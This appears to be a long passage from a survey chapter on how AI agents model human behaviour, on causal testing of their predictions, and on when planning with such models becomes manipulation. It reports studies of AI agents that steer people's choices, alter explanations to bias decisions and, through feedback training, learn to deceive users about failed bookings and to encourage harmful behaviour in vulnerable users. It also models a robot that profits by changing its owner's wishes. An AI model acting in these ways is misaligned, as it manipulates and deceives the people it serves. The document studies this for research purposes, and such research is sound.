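An agent that plans with a model of human behaviour will often consider actions that are missing from the recordings the model was trained on. Suppose a kitchen robot has set out the blue mug every morning and the owner has always used it. One model could fit these recordings with a preference for blue, and another with a habit of taking the nearest mug. Both correctly predict every recorded breakfast. If the robot sets out the white mug instead, the first model predicts that the owner will go to the cupboard for the blue one, and the second predicts that they won't. More recordings of the same routine can't distinguish the two models, but a few mornings with randomly assigned mugs could.

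The objection that Centaur predicts without modelling the mind therefore matters in practice. A shortcut is harmless while the agent behaves as it did in the training data, but it causes errors when the agent tries something new, and a planner searching for the most persuasive message can exploit those errors.

Oh and Gobet measured how well Centaur-style models generalise to new experiments. On familiar experiments, all 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best language model without that fine-tuning. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three did. Larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, even though size hardly mattered on the familiar ones.

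Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur in a new field, using nine studies of how programmers read code, with tasks such as working out what a short program prints. Its predictions were closer to the human answers than Llama's. It also relied less than Llama on participants' earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task. A model that had learned only shortcuts would be expected to do the opposite.

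The choice of model depends on how far the agent will depart from the recorded situations. A small model such as CORE is enough to predict further choices in a familiar task. An agent that will say new things to people needs the broader knowledge of a large language model. Representing people's mental states explicitly can help the builder see why a prediction is wrong. None of these designs guarantees that the model has learned how people respond to an action rather than what they usually do.

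## Testing predictions of how people respond to an action

A model can match recorded behaviour exactly and still be wrong about what an action will achieve. Suppose half of a shop's customers are keen and accept an offer 80% of the time, while the other half are reluctant and accept 20% of the time, whatever the shop's negotiators say. The negotiators can usually tell which kind of customer they have and like to concede something when a deal is close, so they concede to 75% of the keen customers and 25% of the reluctant ones.

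The two groups are the same size, so three-quarters of the customers who get a concession are keen. The acceptance rate after a concession is

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

and without one it is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. A model trained on the shop's records would learn that a concession raises the chance of a deal by 30 percentage points. If the negotiators tossed a coin instead, each option would go to an equal mix of customers, and 50% would accept either way. The concession achieves nothing, and an agent that relied on the model would give something away in every negotiation.

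Let $Y = 1$ if the customer accepts and $Y = 0$ otherwise. $P(Y = 1 \mid a)$ is the probability of acceptance among recorded cases in which the negotiator chose action $a$. $P(Y = 1 \mid \operatorname{do}(a))$ is the probability when someone sets the action to $a$ regardless of the customer. For the concession, these probabilities are 0.65 and 0.5. An agent also knows the conversation so far, $h$, so it needs $P(Y \mid h, \operatorname{do}(a))$, but the shop's records provide only $P(Y \mid h, a)$.

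The two are equal if $h$ includes everything that influenced both the negotiator's choice and the customer's answer. If every transcript showed which kind of customer was speaking, the model could compare keen customers with each other and find that 80% accept with or without a concession. But the negotiators may have judged keenness by tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. Assigning actions at random solves this problem, even if nobody knows what the negotiators noticed. The action also has to be well defined, and the records need enough examples of it.

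### How rarely researchers run this test

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026, most of them on agents that model other agents or people. They looked for experiments that meet three conditions:

1. The system or the experimenter selects the action.
2. A real person responds to it.
3. The model forecasts that response from the action and from information available before it, and the researchers score the forecast against what the person did.

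For 106 of the works, they could classify the main evaluation:

| What the main evaluation tests | Works |
|---|---|
| Inferring what another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| Predicting what follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an assigned action | 9 |

All nine studies in the last row come from tutoring or human-robot interaction, and only two meet the third condition. One of the studies that came close predicted people's trust in a robot from the outcome of the task they had just watched, which the robot couldn't have known before acting.

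Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that qualified. Only three involved people interacting with a system or playing a role themselves. MENTIS, the system from the previous section that tracks physical and mental states, is one of the 25, but its test used fictional characters.

Jiang and Wang's counts describe one sample of papers. One of them, who knew the hypothesis, classified every paper. The other then regraded the decisive cases without seeing those grades and picked out the same two studies. They also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample, but didn't add or remove any papers when they did. A bigger concern is that their original search found neither of the two qualifying studies. They found both only when they went looking for studies that might qualify. There are probably other qualifying studies, especially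 in fields that don't use the term "world model".

### The two studies that qualified

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how people's trust in a robot changes after they watch it work. In the household version, 32 people watched a real robot attempt two similar tasks, such as picking up a can or driving to the door. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of task and whether the robot would succeed or fail, and programmed the failures in advance. Before and after the demonstrations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot's ability to do three other tasks.

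The researchers trained several models on most of the participants and tested them on the rest. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best model's average error was 0.158, or about one point on the original scale. A baseline that kept trust constant had an error of 0.249. A model that tracked a single level of trust, regardless of which task the robot had attempted, had an error of 0.182, so most of the improvement over the baseline didn't depend on knowing the task. The errors also cover ratings given before the demonstrations, so they don't only measure how well the models predicted people's responses to them.

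The best models also predicted trust well for tasks left out of training, but only for ordinary ones. After the robot had avoided obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted that people would trust the robot almost as much to "navigate to the moon" (0.83) as to go to the table (0.86).

*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) studied *Refraction*, a game that teaches fractions by having children split laser beams. The game presents concepts in sets of two to four levels. For about six weeks, the game selected each player's next concept at random from the valid options, and 11,300 players reached the first selection. The researchers trained models to predict what a player would do next, including whether they would quit, and scored the predictions on players left out of training.

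Both studies tested simple responses to a short list of actions, which is far from testing whether a chatbot can predict how someone will reply to a sentence it has just written.

### A negotiation experiment

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would apply the test to a negotiation assistant. Nobody has run it yet. It would go as follows:

1. Write two complete messages for a chosen point in a negotiation. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification.
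2. Train three predictors on one group of participants, then freeze them. The full model uses the conversation and the message. One baseline uses only the conversation, and the other uses only the message, so it predicts that message's average acceptance rate.
3. For each new participant, record all the forecasts before choosing a message.
4. Toss a coin to choose the message, send it word for word, and record whether the participant accepts in the next turn. Leaving the negotiation counts as not accepting.
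5. Compare each predictor's errors on the same responses.

The error measure is the Brier score, $(\hat{p} - Y)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the forecast probability of acceptance. Lower is better. Suppose a participant keeps asking about one particular item, and the full model gives a 0.8 chance that they will accept if the assistant concedes it. The conversation-only baseline says 0.5 and the message-only baseline says 0.6. The coin selects the concession, and the participant accepts. The scores are

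$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{full model:} \quad & (0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04 \\
\text{conversation only:} \quad & (0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.25 \\
\text{message only:} \quad & (0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16
\end{aligned}
$$

so the full model wins by 0.21 and 0.12. If the participant had refused, it would have scored 0.64 and lost by 0.39 and 0.28. When 0.8 is the true probability, the full model beats the conversation-only baseline by an average of $0.8 \times 0.21 - 0.2 \times 0.39 = 0.09$. One response says very little about a forecaster, so the experiment needs many participants.

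On average, a forecaster gets the lowest Brier score by giving the true probability, but that probability depends on how the actions were chosen. In the shop's records, a model that predicts 0.65 after a concession and 0.35 without one scores 0.2275 on average, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. When a coin flip determines who gets a concession, the same model scores 0.2725, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. Testing on the records would therefore select the wrong model.

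The experiment needs both baselines because a model can beat either one without being very useful. If people accept 60% of concessions and 40% of justifications, a model that always predicts those two rates will beat the conversation-only baseline without using any information about the person. A model that identifies agreeable people will beat the message-only baseline even if it doesn't use the message. Jiang and Wang count the test as passed only if the full model beats both baselines and the 95% confidence interval for each improvement is entirely above zero.

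A model can pass this test without predicting which message suits which person. Suppose a concession raises everyone's chance of accepting by 20 percentage points. A model that has learned this and can also recognise agreeable people would beat both baselines, yet it would predict the same benefit from conceding to everyone. A third baseline, which adds a fixed effect for each message to the conversation-only forecast, would test whether the model can tailor its messages.

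Missing replies can also change the result. The forecasts are already on record, so the experimenters can score each missing reply twice, once as an acceptance and once as a refusal. Suppose the full model's average advantage over the conversation-only baseline is 0.09 among recorded replies, and every missing case has the forecasts above. If 10% of replies are missing, the advantage over all participants lies between $0.9 \times 0.09 - 0.1 \times 0.39 = 0.042$ and $0.9 \times 0.09 + 0.1 \times 0.21 = 0.102$. If 20% are missing, the lower limit is just below zero, so the baseline could have done better overall.

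The experiment covers only two messages and one reply. An agent that searches through hundreds of candidate messages can exploit the model's errors, so the model also needs to be tested on the messages the agent picks.

### Predicting average effects

Much more evidence exists on whether language models can predict the results of experiments. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, matching them at least as well as people's forecasts did. A correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right, though, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

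In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked for numerical predictions of the effects. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered them. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Most real effects are small, so predicting zero every time is a reasonable baseline. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was about half that of this baseline (0.021 against 0.040). The models also gave wider uncertainty ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

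These studies meet the first two conditions, since experimenters assigned the actions and real people responded. They don't meet the third because they score predictions about a group's average, as do the tests of experimental effects that Ye and colleagues ran on Chiron. If a concession raises the chance of a deal by 20 percentage points for half of the customers and lowers it by 20 for the rest, a forecast of no average effect is correct but doesn't help the agent decide which customers should get the concession.

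The same limit applies to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The study used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy experiments in which people discussed a decision as equals or advised a leader. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and the human results dated from 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

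*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Li and Ji gave three language models the profiles of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a randomised experiment on climate change messages. The models predicted each person's answers after the message that person had received, and Li and Ji compared the predictions with the real answers. The study seems to meet all three conditions, although the models worked from survey profiles instead of conversations. Jiang and Wang's audit doesn't include it among its 25 language-model works, which is further reason to think that the audit missed some.

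The results suggest that choosing a model by how well it matches people's answers can mean choosing one that is worse at predicting the effect of an action. For example, a message might raise average support for a policy from 55 to 60. One model predicts 65 without the message and 70 with it, so both predictions are off by 10 but the effect is exactly right. A second model predicts 52 and 63. Each prediction is off by only 3, but the predicted effect is 11 instead of 5. The second model matches people's answers better, so it would be chosen even though it gets the effect wrong.

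Li and Ji found this problem in practice. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors on the effects were more than twice as large. They then chose the prompt whose answers best matched those of people who had received no message, as a builder without experimental data would have to do. This prompt made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

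Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with taking action. In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, which suggests that the model partly inferred people's actions from their beliefs. The three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may make smaller errors. The arithmetic still applies to any model, and a builder who wants to know the effect of an action has to test predictions of that effect.

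### Estimating belief change after the conversation

Puppet is a dataset of conversations in which a chatbot may have a hidden incentive. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. They randomly assigned whether the chatbot had a hidden incentive, whether that incentive was harmful or benign, and whether the chatbot could use the person's profile. Participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

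Four language models then read each finished conversation, along with the first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 points. The actual changes averaged 3.3 points with a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an error of about 22. The other models' errors were between 21 and 22, only slightly better. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

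According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs change, but the paper's results are mixed. GPT-4o predicted an average change of 2.0 points, which is too low, while Gemini and Llama predicted 5.5 and 6.1.

Puppet meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the models saw the whole conversation, including the person's replies. If someone thanks the chatbot for changing their mind, for example, their second rating is easy to predict. An agent choosing its next message hasn't yet seen the replies to it. A model could be tested directly on the same participants by having it forecast each person's second rating before the conversation begins, using their profile, their first rating and the chatbot's assigned instructions.

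Predicting belief change after the fact may still be useful for monitoring. Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language on the same conversations. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and it did so weakly (0.14).

### Better predictions and a worse tutor

Even a forecast that passes a direct test may not lead to better decisions. Mandel and colleagues wanted *Refraction* to choose each player's next concept so that players would complete as many concepts as possible. They built models that sort players into hidden states and derived a teaching policy from each model.

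Because the game had chosen concepts at random, the researchers could estimate how well a policy would do without running it. If the game picks one of four valid concepts at random, a quarter of players get the concept the policy would have chosen. The estimate counts each of those players' results four times and ignores everyone else's. It is right on average but noisy, because few players match a policy's choices for long.

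As Mandel and colleagues increased the number of states from 5 to 20, the predictions on held-out data kept improving, but the estimated reward peaked at 10 states and then fell. They never ran the 15- and 20-state policies on real players, so the fall is an estimate and could partly be noise. There is still good reason to expect it, because the prediction score covers everything a player does, including details that don't affect which concept should come next. The researchers compare this to a tea-making robot that learns to predict the exact temperature of a lukewarm kettle, when it only needs to detect whether the water has boiled.

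They therefore chose the 10-state model for its estimated reward and tested its policy on real players, with 500 in each of four groups. The policy earned about 32% more reward than either random choice or the order the game's designers had worked out by hand.

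## How planning with a model of people can become manipulation

The teaching policy in *Refraction* used forecasts of children's behaviour to influence what they did next, which few parents would object to. An agent can use the same kind of forecast to influence people in ways they would object to. Researchers disagree about when influence becomes manipulation.

### Four criteria

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four criteria. The kitchen robot's lie that the mug is already in the dishwasher meets all four.

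- Incentive: influencing the person raises the system's reward, or lowers its error, during training. The robot earns reward for a clear table, and the table is clear sooner if the owner believes the lie.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned about how the influence serves an objective. A robot that picks the lie after comparing response forecasts meets this criterion, but one that produces it while trying out random sentences doesn't.
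- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The owner doesn't know that the robot chose the sentence to make them leave.
- Harm: the person is worse off than if the system had not acted. The owner goes without tea.

The criteria often conflict. An organ-donor form that registers everyone who doesn't opt out works through inertia, which many people won't notice, but it may do a lot of good. It looks like manipulation if covertness is enough, but perhaps not if harm is required. The robot that lies at random meets every criterion except intent. Some researchers avoid these problems by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that picks maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what students believe.

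Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. When people know about the influence, the researchers call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. For example, a chatbot that openly begs a lonely user not to log off hides very little, but many people would still object.

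Whether an AI system has harmed someone depends on the baseline used for comparison. People's views change even without an AI system, so a recommender that leaves someone's politics different from before hasn't necessarily harmed them. Researchers can try to estimate how the person would have changed without the recommender, but they have to decide whether "without" means random recommendations, a competitor's product or no product at all.

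An explicit model of people makes intent easier to test. An assessor can edit the model so that the simulated owner no longer believes the lie, then run the planner again. If the robot now picks a different sentence, it had chosen the lie for its effect on the owner. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test, which checks whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person. This kind of test is much harder to run on a chatbot whose model of people is spread through one large network.

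### An agent trained to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent to steer people using a model of how they choose. Their first task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced in 2019. A person chooses between two squares 100 times and finds out after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the agent decides which of the squares will pay. The agent scores a point whenever the person picks one particular square, the target, but it must set each square to pay on exactly 25 of the 100 trials.

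The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers took recorded choices from 484 people who had played without a steering agent. They trained a small recurrent network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They froze this human model and trained the steering agent against it by reinforcement learning. On each simulated trial, the agent received the human model's internal state and decided where to put the rewards.
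3. They tested the agent on 157 new people. The human model followed each person's real choices to keep its internal state up to date, and the agent used that state to place the next rewards.

Dreamer learns the same way, but with a model of *Minecraft* instead of a model of people. The new participants chose the target square on 70% of trials, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulation, the figure was 76.4%.

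The agent's main strategy was to place rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it. If the human model gives a 0.9 chance that the person will pick the target next, a reward on the other square has only a 0.1 chance of being found. If the agent could place all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, the person would find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 if they were choosing at random. The person would reasonably conclude that the other square rarely gives a reward.

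In the second task, participants had to press a key for a common symbol, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and not press it for a rare one. The agent controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw random sequences. The agent put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them.

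The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant receives 20 units and can invest any number of them with the agent. The experimenter triples the investment, and the agent decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a human model on 232 people who had played against random repayments, then used the model to train two agents. One was rewarded for earning as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, especially when investors were cautious, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. For example, if someone invests 4 units, the agent might return 9 of the resulting 12. If that person later invests all 20, the agent can keep all 60. This agent earned significantly more from its 209 participants than random repayments did.

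The researchers gave the other agent the same human model and changed only its objective, rewarding it for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also built trust with large early repayments, but used the higher investments to even out the earnings. With 155 participants, it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did.

### Why the effect was smaller with real people

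The agent raised the target's share 26.4 percentage points above an even split in simulation, but 20 points with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also point out that an agent that steers people can push them into situations the training data doesn't cover, where it may exploit errors in the model of human behaviour.

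Another of their experiments hints at which explanation matters more. They repeated the procedure with artificial players that followed Q-learning, a simple rule that adjusts an option's estimated value up after a reward and down otherwise. The agent reached 73.8% against its model of these players and 73.4% against the players themselves. The gap was small even though the training data again came from play without a steering agent, so steering doesn't have to produce a large gap. But Q-learning is much easier to model than a person, so this doesn't rule out errors in the human model.

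Each agent barely worked on the kind of learner it wasn't trained for. The agent trained for people reached only 55.2% against simulated Q-learners, and the agent trained for Q-learners reached 58.1% against the model of people. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards on the target were enough to keep them choosing it, and the agent trained for them saved the other square's rewards until late in the game. The agent trained for people began with a run of rewards on the target and started to hide the other square's rewards once the player had settled. Some simulated people tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success, so the agent put a reward on the other square just as they went back. This only works if the agent can predict the next choice, and a player with different habits will find some of the rewards that the agent meant to hide.

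A rule designed by hand, without a learned model of people, can have an effect of this size. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered such a rule in the competition, on the theory that people like regular patterns. It rewards the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals while the person keeps choosing it, and breaks the pattern when they choose something else. People chose the target on 69.8% of trials, about the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' agent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the rule beat every other entry, among 3,521 participants in all.

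The competition's organisers concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models of choice work best. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* reports that the most effective schedule was based on one such model, called CATIE. The accounts probably differ because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that react to the participant. Either way, a good psychological idea can do as well as a trained network on this task.

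The harm in these experiments was small. Under Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule, participants who split their choices about equally between the two squares found 28 rewards on average, and the others found 24.6, a difference worth less than four cents. An agent that steered someone's savings in the same way could do far more harm.

### When it pays to change what someone wants

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their agent for steering people. An ordinary objective can create the same incentive even if its designer only wants satisfied users.

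Suppose the owner asks the kitchen robot to teach them to cook, and gives each session an approval score out of 10. The lessons are hard work and earn 6 points each. The robot could instead spend one session talking the owner out of the idea. That session earns only 2 points, but afterwards the owner is happy with ready meals and gives every session 9. Over $n$ sessions, the totals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
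\text{serve the present wishes:} \quad & 6n \\
\text{change the wishes:} \quad & 2 + 9(n-1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Teaching scores higher over one session (6 points to 2) and over two (12 to 11). From three sessions on, changing the owner's wishes scores higher, by 20 to 18 at first and then by a growing margin. But by the owner's original wishes, a ready meal might deserve only 1 point, so changing the wishes would earn $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$ points over three sessions, compared with 18 for teaching.

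The robot's forecasts in this example are all correct, so this isn't model exploitation. A more accurate human model wouldn't help, because the objective rewards the wrong plan.

The attempt doesn't even have to be reliable. Suppose it works with probability $q$, and if it fails the robot goes back to teaching. Changing the owner's wishes then pays on average when

$$q > \frac{4}{3(n-1)}$$

This is 0.67 for three sessions but 0.13 for eleven. A robot with a long horizon would try to change the owner's mind even if its model of people predicted that the attempt would probably fail.

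Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change $\theta$, just as it could change the owner's beliefs, $b$, in the kitchen example. The reward, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, depends on $\theta$, so the same event can get different scores before and after the person changes.

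The designer now has to decide whose judgment counts. The table applies three possible answers to three sessions with the robot. I assume that after one session changes the owner's mind, the owner would look back and give it 8 points instead of 2.

| Wishes used to score each session | Three lessons | Change the wishes, then two ready meals |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's wishes at the time | 18 | 20 |
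| The owner's wishes at the end | 18 | 26 |
| The owner's original wishes | 18 | 4 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to scoring each action by people's wishes at the time. Standard training on human ratings is more like scoring by their wishes at the end, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. This gives the agent even more freedom to change those wishes, since the first, unwelcome step no longer lowers its score. In the example, changing the owner's wishes would score 8 points within a single session, compared with 6 for leaving them alone.

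Using the original wishes can trap people, though it looks safe here. If the owner had first been content with ready meals and later wanted to cook, the robot would try to talk them out of it. Relying on original wishes can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that counts only his original ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it.

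In another of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first gives a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one gives a reward of 100. If the recommender keeps showing them, the total reward is positive from the third step on. Bob would never want to see them before the change but always would afterwards, so no policy is best by both standards.

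The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob is right. If the robot had persuaded an owner who wanted ready meals to learn to cook, the same numbers could describe influence that many people would welcome. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, and that judgment has to come from outside the model.

How far ahead the agent plans also affects its incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems, that when rewards reflect a person's wishes at the time, changing the person becomes the best plan over a long enough horizon if the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run. A short horizon removes that incentive but can create others. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll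 and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either reward influence that people wouldn't want or make the agent too cautious to be much use.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

Many people now make decisions with AI advice, which often comes with an explanation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether they could use a model of human behaviour to alter the explanations and so change people's decisions.

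Li and Yin used four tasks: judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. Participants saw the case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin then trained a small network on data from 42 to 80 people per task to predict the participant's decision. It was right in 65% to 79% of cases.

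They then chose a target decision for each case. In the reoffending task, for instance, the target was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "won't reoffend" for every white one. They started with random scores and adjusted the explanation step by step to make the target decision more likely according to the human model. The AI's recommendation didn't change, and the scores still had to support it on balance.

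New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw standard ones in three of eight comparisons, and a fourth was close to significance. The gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend, was larger in the income and reoffending tasks. The gap in false negatives was larger in the task of spotting biased text. One of the three significant results came from the task with the least accurate human model, which was right only 65% of the time, so a model can be poor at predicting individual decisions and still be good enough to shift them on average.

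Li and Yin also used the same human models to help people, by steering them toward the decision recommended by a method that combines the AI's judgment with the person's own. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was judging toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

In both experiments, participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the changes, though similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that. If Li and Yin are right, the helpful explanations were as covert as the harmful ones, and the only difference was the harm. A participant could reasonably object even to the helpful ones, because they only appeared to give the AI's reasons.

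### Manipulation without a separate human model

An agent can learn to manipulate people without an explicit model of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from users played by other language models. The feedback was like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in real products. The chatbot had no planner and no component for forecasting users' responses. Over several rounds, training made it more likely to write the kind of message that users had liked.

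The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in most cases at the start. In each of four settings, it learned something harmful:

- With users who wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
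- With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, even about extreme views.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then changed the users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint. To treat the two groups differently, the chatbot had to tell them apart, so it had learned at least a little of what a model of people would contain. On public tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

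It is harder to say whether the chatbot had intent. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in writing before it answered, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it justified deceiving the user for the same reason. But such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Filtering the training data with a second language model had mixed results. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

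These experiments show that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the third setting unrealistic. The chatbots were also small and are now old, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Manipulation appeared even though the training covered only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

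*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one of the paper's experiments, either a person or OpenAI's o3 model tried to change which policy a participant chose. The experiment was small, with 78 usable trials for o3, but it involved real people.

Removing the human model from an agent is therefore no guarantee against manipulation, and it makes intent harder to test.

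### Influence that people want

Many uses of a model of people don't involve influencing them. If the kitchen robot predicts that the owner is about to reach across the table, it can hold back the hot pan until the owner's hand is out of the way. The robot uses the prediction to adjust only its own behaviour.

Influence can also help the person being influenced. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that steers people towards choices that reveal their goals. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to be making pancakes or muffins. Both require batter, so the robot can't tell which it is by watching the person mix. If the robot helps finish the batter quickly, the person then has to reach for either a frying pan or a muffin tin. If people making pancakes take the pan first 90%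 of the time and people making muffins do so 10% of the time, seeing the person take the pan raises the probability of pancakes from 0.5 to 0.9.

The robot looks for states where the actions it would expect under each possible goal differ most. Its planner weighs the information it would gain against progress on the task. In cooking tasks with up to 30 possible meals, in simulation and with a real robot, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than other methods.

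The same method helped a robot catch people faster in a game of hide-and-seek. The robot worked against the person's goal and didn't announce its plan, so it met the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation, because the players had agreed to let an opponent try to outwit them.

Consent also explains why tutoring is usually acceptable. A student who signs up for maths lessons has asked the tutor to change what they know, and a tutor that forecasts which exercise will help most is doing what the student wants. The tutor could explain how it picks exercises without becoming less effective. By contrast, if Dezfouli and colleagues' agent revealed which square was about to give a reward, people would pick that square and the agent would lose its influence over them.

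## Measuring whether an agent manipulates people

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for a dishwasher that costs at most £400. The shop earns more on a £600 model, and the assistant has hidden instructions to sell that one. The customer buys it. An assessor can't tell from the sale alone whether the assistant manipulated the customer, because some customers would have decided to spend more anyway. The assessor can measure four things:

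- Wording: how many of the assistant's replies contain a manipulative tactic, such as a false claim that only two machines are left.
- Change: how many more customers buy the £600 model after talking to this assistant than after talking to one without the hidden instructions.
- Harm: whether the purchase goes against what the customer wanted before the conversation.
- Dependence on the person: whether the assistant drops the false claim when a customer is likely to check the stock.

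If what an agent says depends on whom it is talking to, that is evidence of intent. An assistant that makes a claim only to trusting customers, for example, is choosing the claim for its effect. To test for this, the assessor has to run the same agent on people who differ only in how easy they are to sway, which is practical only in simulation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot would fail such a test, because it learned to give harmful encouragement only to the simulated users who rewarded it. Trials with real people mostly measure how the people change, and some also measure the agent's wording.

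### A trial with hidden incentives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted one of three assistants built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Each participant played someone with a set of problems, which were either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or personal difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one option that suited the person's stated needs and three that were harmful in different ways. For a purchase, the harmful options might be a product that didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

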